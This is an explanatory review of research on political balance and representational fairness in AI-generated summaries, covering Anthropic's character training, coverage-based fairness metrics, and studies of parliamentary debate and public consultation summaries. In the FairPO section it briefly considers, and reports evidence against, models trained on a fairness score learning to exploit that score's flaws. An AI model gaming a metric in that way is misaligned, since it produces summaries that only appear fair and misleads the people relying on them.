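Developers can also train for balance directly. According to Fortune, Anthropic has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The company calls the method character training and writes the traits in the first person. One is a commitment to telling people the truth even when they would prefer to hear something else. Under the traits that concern politics, Claude should discuss complex issues without partisan framing and acknowledge both traditional and progressive perspectives.

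Willison (2024) quotes the company's account of the procedure. Claude first writes messages that a user might send about a trait, such as questions about values. It then writes several answers to each message in keeping with its traits and ranks them by how well they fit. A preference model, a kind of reward model, learns from these rankings and guides further training. People write and adjust the traits but don't have to rate the answers.

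Anthropic prefers to give Claude broad traits rather than narrow opinions, because it wants Claude to respond with judgement to the variety of moral views in the world. But a broad trait doesn't set a measurable target for how much space each side gets. Acknowledging progressive and traditional perspectives only requires including them, which one sentence could do. Since Claude ranks its own answers, the training could also fail to correct an imbalance that Claude doesn't notice. Training for truthfulness might even work against the political traits, if the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in small reward models also arises in large ones.

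Claude Opus 4.8's results in the rerun are what successful training for even-handedness might look like. On the live disputes, with no instructions, all of its answers included both sides, and most showed no preference. These results are weak evidence that the traits were responsible, because GPT-5.5 differs from Claude in much more than character training. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan on the Post's test. Budak wants companies to be clearer about the values in their systems. For character training, the most useful disclosure would be a comparison of the same model with and without the traits, including how many words it gives each side.

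## Summaries of many documents

A model summarising a set of documents could give each side the same share of the summary as it has of the documents. If three quarters of a hotel's reviews are favourable, three quarters of the summary would be too. Researchers call this standard proportional representation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that it ignores repetition among the documents. They propose equal coverage, which requires documents from each side to be equally likely to have their content reflected in the summary.

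How fair a model appears depends heavily on whether fairness means proportional representation or equal coverage. In tests of thirteen models, GPT-3.5 ranked first under proportional representation but eighth under equal coverage. No model fully met either standard, and which side was overrepresented depended on whether the sources were tweets, news articles or reviews.

### In proportion to the sources

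Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, set out the main options for dividing a summary of tweets among groups. The programs they tested made each summary by selecting 50 tweets from a large collection, so the researchers could count how many came from each group. Equal representation gives every group the same number of tweets, while proportional representation gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the collection. A looser rule, borrowed from US employment policy, requires that no group's selection rate fall below 80% of the highest group's rate.

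One collection had 2,505 tweets by women and 1,532 by men about the allergy drug Claritin. In a 50-tweet summary, equal representation would mean 25 tweets from each group, and proportional representation about 31 from women and 19 from men. A program called ClusterRank picked 33 from women and 17 from men, so a man's tweet was 84% as likely to be included as a woman's. This passes the 80% rule, which requires that figure to be at least 80%. Another program, LexRank, picked 34 and 16. In a summary this short, that one-tweet difference lowers the figure to 77%, which fails.

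Dash and colleagues did not recommend one standard over the others, because different uses may call for different ones. Later research mostly adopted the proportional standard. Current models write their own sentences, so a researcher must first work out which side each sentence represents. Huang, Fayek and Zhang did this to compare the share of left-leaning sentences in a summary with the share of left-leaning tweets in the source. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of language models with some of their parameters removed, still used the proportional standard. Its human raters had to pick the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions was closest to that of the reviews.

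### The objection from repetition

Suppose eight people review a hotel. Six reviews are positive, and all six praise the view. The other two are negative, with one complaining of noise and the other of a slow lift. A summary with one sentence on each of the three points leaves nothing out, but only a third of it is positive, compared with 75% of the reviews. A summary with three sentences praising the view and one about the noise would match the 75%, but it would repeat itself and leave out the lift.

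This is Li and colleagues' main objection to proportional representation. They add that a model can use words to show how common an opinion is. For example, "Most guests loved the view" shows that the praise was common without giving it more room than a complaint.

Their alternative, Equal Coverage, starts from the documents. Another model splits the summary into simple statements of one fact each, and the researchers remove statements that repeat one another. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, then estimates the probability that each document supports each statement. It reads long documents in chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability. If a summary has *m* statements, the coverage of document *d* is its average probability over all of them:

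c(d) = (1/m) Σ p(d, s).

Let C be the average coverage of all the documents, and C_k the average for the documents in group *k*, such as the positive reviews. With K groups, the score is

EC = (1/K) Σ |C − C_k|.

A score of 0 is perfectly fair, and higher scores are less fair.

For the hotel, we can set each probability to 1 if the review makes the point and 0 if it doesn't. Each review supports exactly one sentence of the three-sentence summary, so both groups have a coverage of 1/3 and the score is 0.

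Now suppose that the summary has only two sentences of equal length, one on the view and one on the noise. Each positive review supports half of the summary. Among the negative reviews, one supports half and the other supports none of it, for an average of 1/4. The average for all eight reviews is (6 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/8 = 0.4375, so

EC = (|0.4375 − 0.5| + |0.4375 − 0.25|)/2 = 0.125.

| Summary | Positive share of sentences | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | Equal Coverage score |
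|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, noise and lift | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| View and noise | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| View three times, noise once | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| View only | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A swimming pool that no review mentions | None from the reviews | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the summary that gives each side equal space is less fair than the one that gives complaints two thirds of the space. The repetitive summary gets the same score as the summary about the view and the noise, because the procedure removes repeated sentences before scoring. With two groups, the score is always half the difference between their coverage values.

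### What Equal Coverage leaves out

The formula doesn't account for the size of each group. If 600 guests had praised the view and the same two had complained, the summary with three sentences would still score 0, though 99.7% of guests were happy and two thirds of the text was critical. Li and colleagues would address this by writing "almost everyone loved the view", but including such a phrase wouldn't change the score. In a public consultation, ignoring group size could be a welcome protection for a small minority or a distortion.

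A group gets more space when its members say different things. If ten unhappy guests each had a different complaint, mentioning their view once would no longer be enough, and the summary would need a sentence on each complaint to score 0. That is fair to a guest whose problem nobody else noticed, but it also lets a group claim more of the summary by varying its complaints. Under proportional representation, by contrast, a group gains space by adding people who say the same thing.

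The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A summary that no document supports treats every group equally, so it scores as perfectly fair. Li and colleagues also tested summaries made of sentences picked at random from the sources, and on all five of their datasets these scored at least as well as the fairest model. On news articles about disputed claims, the random summaries scored 0.018 and the models between 0.112 and 0.142. The cause may be similar, since a sentence taken from one article often has little support in the others, which keeps coverage of every group low and leaves little room for a difference between them. Equal Coverage scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a check that the summary reflects its sources well.

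### Scoring a system across many summaries

A single Equal Coverage score describes one summary, and averaging the scores shows how uneven a system's summaries typically are. The average doesn't show whether the same group loses every time. Li and colleagues' second measure, Coverage Parity, does. For each document, it takes the difference between the document's coverage and the average coverage of its own set, c(d) − C. It then averages these differences over every document of group *k* in the whole test collection. If M_k is that average,

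CP = (1/K) Σ |M_k|.

A positive M_k means that the system over-represents the group, and a negative one means that it under-represents it.

Suppose a system summarises two hotels like the one above and mentions only the view and the noise for both. Positive reviews are 0.0625 above average and negative ones 0.1875 below it, so Coverage Parity is 0.125. Now suppose the second hotel is the reverse of the first, with six guests complaining of noise and two praising different things, one of which the summary mentions. Equal Coverage is still 0.125 for each summary. But across both hotels, the differences for positive reviews average (6 × 0.0625 − 2 × 0.1875)/8 = 0, as do those for negative reviews, so Coverage Parity is 0.

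The contrast is much like that between the absolute and signed averages of word differences. Coverage Parity shares the signed average's weakness, so it gives the system in the second case a perfect score even though that system favoured the majority at both hotels.

When summarizing sets of product reviews, GPT-3.5 over-represented negative reviews whether most of the set was negative or positive. Llama 2 70B over-represented whichever kind was in the majority. It also had the best Coverage Parity score on that dataset, probably in part because the two tendencies offset each other. Li and colleagues tried to limit this problem by testing equal numbers of sets dominated by each group, but opposite tendencies can still cancel out within such a sample.

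### Thirteen models and five datasets

The thirteen models came from the GPT, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Claude families and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe older models. Each model summarised 300 sets of documents from each of five datasets. A set contained eight Amazon reviews, 20 or 30 tweets, or four to eight news articles. Summaries were 100 words long for news and 50 for reviews and tweets.

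| Sources | Most over-represented group | Most under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative (all 13 models) | Positive (11), neutral (2) |
| Tweets by political leaning | Left (13) | Centre (13) |
| Tweets for or against a person or cause | For (13) | Against (13) |
| News by political leaning | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (13) |
| News for or against a disputed claim | Against (13) | For (13) |

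The differences ran in much the same direction across models, but most were small. For tweets grouped by political leaning, Coverage Parity ranged from 0.003 to 0.007, so on average a group's coverage was less than one percentage point from the norm. Random selections scored 0.003. The largest value for any model was 0.037, for Claude 3 Haiku on disputed claims.

The same models favoured left-leaning tweets and underrepresented left-leaning news articles, so a simple political lean doesn't explain these results. Some of the pattern may come from the sources, because an article that rejects a rumour usually retells it as well. One article in the dataset opened with a denial that the singer Robert Plant had turned down a Led Zeppelin reunion, then recounted the rumour in detail, including the claim that he tore up the contract. Such an article can support statements from both sides of the summary,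 which would raise its coverage even if the summary did not favour it.

Two other studies offer some support for the tilt towards negative reviews. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the tone of Amazon reviews with that of their summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5 and in 21.2% of those by a small Phi-3 model. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) suggests how a summary can become more negative without inventing anything. Its researchers read 159 neutral news articles whose AI summaries were all more negative than the originals. The summaries generally kept the criticism and dropped most of the context that softened it. Summaries of product reviews may drop qualifications in the same way.

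In Li and colleagues' tables, no model is the fairest on both measures. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall score for Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B for Coverage Parity. The paper's abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model, which led neither ranking but had the best average of the two. Rankings differ even more between standards of fairness. Mixtral was the least fair of the thirteen models under proportional representation but ranked sixth under Equal Coverage. For individual summaries, the two scores were almost uncorrelated on most datasets.

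The scores also depend on the entailment model. When the researchers replaced it with two others, the ranking of models by Coverage Parity stayed broadly similar on four datasets, with rank correlations of 0.61 or more. On tweets grouped by political leaning, the correlations with the original ranking were −0.13 and 0.01, so it is more or less unknown which model is fairest to left and right on Twitter.

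### What the human raters compared

Li and colleagues also tested whether Equal Coverage or proportional representation agrees better with human judgement. They picked 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed. Three people rated each summary as fair or as leaning positive or negative. Their ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8.

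The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant. A simpler test gives weaker evidence, since 25 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. The raters also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42.

The raters' instructions matter more than the sample size. They defined a fair summary as one that mentions about the same proportion of the distinct positive opinions as of the distinct negative ones. By that rule, the summary of the view and the noise leans positive, because it includes the only compliment and one of two complaints. The raters applied a definition close to Equal Coverage, so the result shows that the formula captures the definition fairly well. It doesn't show that people would choose that definition if nobody gave them one. The raters in *Less Is More?* followed the opposite rule, as instructed.

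### Political news in 2026

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested thirteen newer models with openly available weights on 181 news events. The events had about four articles each on average, with at least one from a left-leaning publisher, one from a centrist publisher and one from a right-leaning publisher. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

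The study scores summaries on both standards. "Equal fairness" is the gap between the largest and smallest shares of a summary's sentences given to any political leaning. "Ratio fairness" is the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the articles. The two conflict whenever the articles are uneven. If two articles are from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, an exactly proportional summary has a gap of 25 percentage points, while a summary split into equal thirds doesn't match the articles' mix. Three further measures cover neutral wording, how many of the people and organisations in the articles appear in the summary, and whether the tone towards them stays the same. No model family did well on all five measures.

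The clearest test used equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so under both standards each side should get a third of the summary. A classifier estimated the political mix of the summaries.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
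| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

All thirteen models gave the centre less than a third of the space. The lowest share was 4.1%, from Qwen2.5 3B. Most models gave the right the largest share. Li and colleagues had also found that news summaries tended to favour the right, but in their tests the left lost the most space.

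Some of the shortfall may come from the classifier. The articles' labels are ratings of their publishers, while the classifier labels the summaries based on their text. If it rarely labels any text as centrist, even a word-for-word copy of the articles would appear to underrepresent the centre. Running the classifier on the articles would show how large this effect is.

The study's main finding is that medium-sized models, such as Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were often fairer than both larger and smaller models in the same family. This holds for the five measures taken together, which the researchers judged partly by the area each model fills on a radar chart. That area changes with the order of the measures around the circle. The finding doesn't hold in the test with balanced articles, where the gap between the largest and smallest share was narrowest for the smallest Gemma and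 Llama models and for the largest Qwen model. Li and colleagues had found that larger models were usually fairer, with exceptions in the Llama and GPT families. The two studies give no good reason to choose a model by its size if the aim is an even summary.

The order of the articles made no significant difference to the fairness of the summaries, whether the researchers put articles from the left, centre or right first or shuffled them. This suggests that people who paste a set of articles into a chatbot need not worry about the order, though the result may not extend to much longer sets, since the researchers kept the articles on each event under 5,000 words.

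### Asking for a fairer summary

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested prompts that had models count before writing. For the hotel, the model would first count the positive and negative reviews among the eight, then write a summary that represents each side in proportion. One of the study's scores measures how far each side's share of the summary differs from its share of the sources. Counting lowered that score from 30.2 to 25.9 for GPT-4o mini when the prompt also told it to think step by step. But the plain counting prompt raised the score from 28.0 to 33.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. A small model may count badly, and following a wrong count can make a summary worse than not counting at all.

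Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried four other prompts on political news, and none helped every model. Step-by-step guidelines for representing several viewpoints gave the most consistent gains. Telling the model each publisher's political leaning worked less well. In all three model families, the prompts also made summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, so a summary can look more balanced because it is vaguer.

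A second approach, called reranking, is to write several summaries and keep the best. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write nine summaries of what one political side argued in a set of texts, and another model scored each for completeness and accuracy. Human annotators found that the top-scoring summaries included 41.0% of that side's main points, compared with 34.7% for single attempts. Training the model to prefer its own high-scoring summaries raised the share to 43.7%.

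Even the best method left out more than half the points. The score is an average over summaries of both sides, so it can't show whether they included the same share of each side's points. If one side had 57% of its points included and the other 25%, the average would still be 41%. Applying the method to a two-sided summary would require a scorer that compares the sides.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried something closer to that. In each model family, the largest model compared the summaries written by all the models in the family and picked the fairest. For Llama, this improved equal fairness and did little harm on other measures. For Qwen it changed almost nothing, and for Gemma it improved ratio fairness but worsened most other measures. Judging which of two summaries is fairer overall may be harder than judging how many points one includes.

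### Training on the fairness score

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models directly on Equal Coverage. Their method, FairPO, has the model summarise a set of documents, then finds which group the summary favours most and which it neglects most. The model then writes two more summaries, one after FairPO removes a tenth of the documents, all from the favoured group, and one after it instead removes a tenth from the neglected group. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred example and the worst becomes the rejected one. Training gives extra weight to examples that offset the model's overall lean, which is meant to improve Coverage Parity.

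The scores below are averages over product reviews and two sets of tweets, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Equal Coverage, before and after | Coverage Parity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

The training improved Coverage Parity by 62% to 73%, but Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%. It removed most of the models' consistent leans but left individual summaries nearly as uneven as before. A shopping site that publishes thousands of summaries would treat positive and negative reviews more equally overall, though someone who reads only one would notice little benefit.

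The researchers trained and tested the models on the same measure, but two checks suggest that the models didn't learn to exploit its flaws by, for instance, writing statements that few documents support. A separate grader model rated the summaries no less factual than before. And when people compared 30 pairs of summaries, they judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and those from ordinary preference training fairer in 9. By contrast, asking the models for fairness in the prompt made their summaries more even but lowered their quality, drastically for Gemma.

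### Merging opinions before writing

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm, rather than the model that writes the summary, to decide what to include. In the paper's test on film reviews, a model first turns each review into a list of verdicts on seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. The algorithm then looks for the combined set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the reviews, and averages the candidates if several tie. Finally, a language model puts the merged verdicts into words.

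How well a minority view is represented depends on how the algorithm adds up disagreement. If it uses a plain sum and treats each aspect separately, it in effect takes a majority vote on each one. If six critics liked the pacing and two didn't, the merged verdict on pacing will be "good".

The method helped weak models most. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they included the important and disputed opinions. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.45 when it combined the reviews by itself and 6.89 with merged verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.84 to 7.21. Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5 72B, a far larger model that had already read the reviews and extracted the verdicts.

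The results for GPT-5 were mixed. With merged verdicts, its summaries were more accurate about whether each opinion was positive or negative (7.06 to 7.60), and the reviews supported more of what it wrote (8.11 to 8.52). But its scores fell for including opinions (7.03 to 6.88) and for showing where critics disagreed (6.66 to 5.13). A strong model can evidently work out the disagreements from the reviews, and a list of merged verdicts gives it less information about them.

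In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) adapted the two coverage measures to AI search, where the system chooses which documents to summarise instead of being given a fixed set.

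## Summaries of parliamentary debates and public consultations

A summary of a parliamentary debate has to show who said what, as well as which opinions came up. *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025; extended April 2026) tested how well language models do this with debates from the European Parliament. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties more fully. Summarising in stages reduced the omission of mid-debate speakers but not the other two effects. In a separate study of public consultations, summaries represented unusual opinions slightly worse than common ones, but the grader model's ratings match people's only moderately.

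### Reconstructing a speech from the summary

The 2025 version of the Parliament study covers 93 debates from 2019 to 2025, with 2,976 speeches by 719 speakers from nine party groups. The model first turns each speech into notes under fixed headings: a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. It then summarizes the debate from all the notes.

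To score a summary, a second model, Qwen3, receives it with a speaker's name and tries to fill in the same headings for that speaker. A measure called BERTScore then compares the result with the original notes. It pairs each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text, so a paraphrase gets credit. The scores aren't percentages, so 0.24 doesn't mean that the summary kept 24% of a speech.

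Suppose a member argues that a law on batteries would ruin small firms and asks for a two-year delay. If the summary reports both points under her name, Qwen3 can reconstruct them. If it attributes the worry about small firms only to "some members", Qwen3 can't link it to her and she scores zero, although her argument is in the text. If it reports that she wanted to scrap the law, the reconstruction will be wrong. The method therefore doesn't measure word share, and a summary that gave 200 words to each camp but named nobody would score close to zero.

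The 2026 version measures omission and misrepresentation separately. Recall is how much of the original speech appears in the reconstruction, and it is low when the summary leaves things out. Precision is how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, and it is low when the summary attributes things to the speaker that they didn't say. When Qwen3 finds nothing about a speaker, the researchers set recall to 0 and precision to 1, because the summary attributed nothing false to that speaker.

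That rule is sensible for one speaker but can make party averages misleading. Suppose that every reconstruction with any content has a precision of 0.6. A party whose members all appear in the summary would average 0.6, while a party with half its members missing would average 0.8, because each missing member scores 1, and would seem more accurately reported. Averaging precision over only the speakers who appear would avoid this. Recall doesn't have this problem, and the study's main finding about parties is based on recall.

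The choice of Qwen3 seems to matter little. Three other models repeated the reconstruction for 147 speeches, and the scores from any two of the four models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

### The middle of the debate

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that relates a speaker's score to their place in the debate. The 2025 coefficients imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries would score 0.33 for the first speaker, 0.21 for one in the middle and 0.23 for the last. For Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the figures are 0.15, 0.08 and 0.32. Summaries by Phi-4 and the similarly small Mistral 7B left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its scores fell gently from 0.25 at the start to 0.19 at the end. The 2026 version tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which under-represented the middle when they did not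 summarise in stages.

An order effect gives sides unequal space when members of one side speak one after another. In an example from Portland State University, a summariser received 90 tweets grouped by dialect, 30 from each of three groups. Four of the summary's six sentences represented the first group, and one represented each of the others. Opponents of a bill could similarly get less space in a debate summary if they all spoke after its sponsors and before the closing speeches.

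The usual explanation starts with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each piece of the input influences the text a model writes. *The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes the pattern to two competing effects. Most chat models process each word using only the words before it, so the opening speech can influence the processing of more text than a later speech can. Many models also weaken the connection between words as the distance between them grows, which favours the text just before the answer. A speech in the middle gets neither advantage in full. The first few words may also absorb a lot of attention even if they mean little, an effect that *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) calls an "attention sink".

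Training also contributes to the dip in the middle. In the experiments of *Lost in the Middle* (2025), training models to retrieve information from anywhere in a long input made them favour the start, while training them on tasks weighted towards recent information made them favour the end. Training on both produced the dip. The paper concludes that the dip comes from these demands rather than a real loss of information, which suggests that a different procedure could recover the missing speeches.

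The dip is common but not universal. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the start and others the end, and the strength of the effect depends on the task and input length. In *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test, accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks involving words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when restoring a missing sentence, perhaps because they relied on superficial cues. Anyone building a summariser would have to test their model on debates of the intended length.

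### Languages and parties

The 2026 version also found that summaries were less faithful for speakers of languages with less text available for training models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 showed a clear penalty for languages other than English. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no such penalty for speeches in the middle of a debate, but only because they represented those speeches so badly in every language. The paper plots these effects without stating their size in the text, but it reports that speaking order mattered more than language.

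Cunningham and colleagues found the penalty whether a model worked from the Parliament's English text or from the original languages, although they had expected official translations to help. One possible reason is that the Parliament often translates through a third language, so errors can enter at two steps. Another is that the scoring method works less well in languages with little text, as the researchers acknowledge, in which case part of the penalty would be measurement error. Bilingual readers could score a sample of the summaries to estimate how much.

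The clearest difference between parties was in recall. The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre members had said. Phi-4's staged summaries had a similar lean, but its ordinary summaries omitted too many speakers to compare parties. In the 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented The Left, the group furthest to the left, better than the other groups, especially the far-right Identity and Democracy group.

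Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because it would probably lower The Left's scores. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that models translated speeches by the large parties better than those by outsider parties, including The Left under its earlier name. The cause could be a political preference in the models, but the comparison between parties adjusts only for when people spoke. If left-wing members made longer speeches or more specific proposals, their contributions might be easier to include in a summary. Matching speeches by length and topic would be a fairer test.

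### Asking for equal attention, and summarising in stages

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The more elaborate remedy adds stages and has two versions.

With one stage, the model makes notes on each speech separately and then writes the summary from the notes. No speech can disappear at the first step, because the model reads each one alone. But a long debate still puts up to 70 sets of notes into a single input, and the model may overlook those in the middle.

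With two stages, the model makes the same notes and then sorts them by heading. It summarises the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, then combines the four summaries into one. For the battery law, it would condense everyone's demands for delay, exemptions or stricter limits into one summary of proposals before summarising the whole debate.

All the procedures in the 2025 version began with notes on each speech, so its results show what the second stage adds. The table gives the scores from the fitted curves for the first, middle and last speaker, in that order.

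| Model | One stage | One stage, with a request for equal attention | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.16, 0.09, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

Asking for equal attention barely improved the two small models' summaries. It made Claude's summaries more thorough about the first speaker and no better about the middle one, which widened the gap between them. GPT-4.1 covered middle speakers much better, but it still covered the last speaker less well.

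Summarizing in two stages made scores more even across speaking positions for every model, but not always by raising the lowest scores. GPT-4.1's scores rose throughout the debate. Claude's gap between the first and middle speakers halved because the first speaker's score fell, while the middle speaker's did not rise. Phi-4's score rose from 0.08 to 0.13 for the middle of the debate and fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for the end. A parliament that wanted equal treatment might accept this, but a reader who wanted to know what members had said could reasonably prefer Claude's uneven one-stage summary.

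In the 2026 results, only the two-stage version reduced the order effect in all five models, and the one-stage version made it worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The researchers think the fixed headings are important, since earlier attempts to summarise unstructured documents in stages had failed.

Neither version solved the other two problems. Staging did not clearly help with languages, except for those with a medium amount of text when Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. It also made the difference between parties easier to see, because fewer speakers were missing altogether. This would be expected if long inputs cause the order effect but not the other two problems, since staging changes only how much text a model processes at once.

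Another option is to shuffle the speeches, which Portland State University presents as the fix for its tweets. This would stop one side from always having the worst position. But some speeches would still be in the middle, and a debate makes less sense when replies come before the speeches they answer.

### Opposition that disappears

A summary can name every speaker and still not convey how contested a proposal was. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) measured this by mapping which arguments supported or attacked each provision of a proposal, first in the debate and then in its summary.

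Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument from a speech with 0.2. Three independent supporting arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, because each additional argument adds a little less than the one before. Subtracting one attack with a strength of 0.2 leaves 0.29, so the provision moves 29% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.64. When the attacks are stronger than the support, it moves towards 0 instead. Arguments about other arguments change those arguments' strengths in the same way.

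One provision called for the European Union to continue its Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slight net opposition, but 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. Claude Sonnet's summary kept five supporting arguments and six attacks, for a strength of 0.54. Across a whole debate, the average share of arguments in favour of a provision rose from 50% to 65% in Haiku's summary and to 52% in Sonnet's. Someone who read only Haiku's summary would think the Parliament broadly agreed.

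The study is a proof of concept and reports results for only two debates. In the four summaries, between 19% and 53% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate. These shares are low, but the measure counts even a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 as a failure. The argument maps are also rough. Haiku 4.5 drew them, and it matched human labels for 68% of argument pairs in a test where the human annotators agreed on 77%. It labelled the complaint that the report could worsen inequality by helping large firms as an attack on Better Regulation, though it is hardly an attack on that programme. Still, a change from 0.47 to 0.89 is too large for the cut-off to explain, and the lists of arguments show where it came from.

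### Minority opinions in public consultations

The European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act drew 4,325 responses in 2025, according to *Traceable by Design* (2026). In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that officials struggle to find the substance in so much text, much of it duplicated. They want AI to help summarise it, but warn that AI summaries often under-represent minority views.

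The largest test of that warning is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced the DeliberationBank dataset. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping, 300 Americans wrote their opinion. Five models produced 750 summaries from groups of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on informativeness, neutrality, suitability for policymakers and representativeness, meaning how far it reflected the rater's own perspective.

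The researchers trained a small grader model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings and used it to score summaries from 18 models. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose with the number of opinions summarised, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether tariffs would help or harm the United States, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition included everyone who said, when asked, that their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, software mapped the opinions by meaning and selected the 10% that were most isolated. The software looked for isolated opinions on tariffs separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents, and for isolated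 opinions on AI within each of eight topics.

| Definition of a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who say their view is unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software finds unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Both kinds of minority got lower representativeness scores than everyone else. Under the software's definition, the gap averaged 0.036 over all ten questions and was similar for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the effect. The gap is modest, equal to about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale and roughly half the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

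Fewer than 10% of the people who met at least one of the two definitions met both. For example, someone who wrote that the effect of tariffs was still uncertain felt unusual but gave a view similar to many others'. Another person, who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, didn't feel unusual even though the argument was rare.

Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a question. The software selects both unusual supporters and unusual opponents, so a summary could neglect both groups and still give the two camps equal space. Some gap is also unavoidable, because under proportional representation, a 500-word summary of 1,000 opinions would give half a word to an argument that one person made. Equal coverage would be a stricter standard here, but the study didn't apply it to the two camps.

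In the same paper, GPT-5 mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and people's scores neither rose nor fell steadily with their place in the list. This doesn't rule out a dip in the middle, but the researchers saw no sign that position was a major source of bias. The contrast with parliament may come from repetition among the comments. If fifty people say that tariffs raise prices, the summary can represent the one in position 500 by using what the others wrote, whereas a member of parliament needs to appear by name.

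### Grader models and human ratings

DeliberationJudge exists because general-purpose models were poor substitutes for the human raters. The models received the same instructions, opinions and summaries, but their scores never had a correlation above 0.4 with the human scores on any quality. Averaged over the qualities, the correlation was about 0.20 for the best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 0.48 for DeliberationJudge. The agreement between graders in Anthropic's political tests was far more reassuring, though raw agreement and correlation aren't directly comparable.

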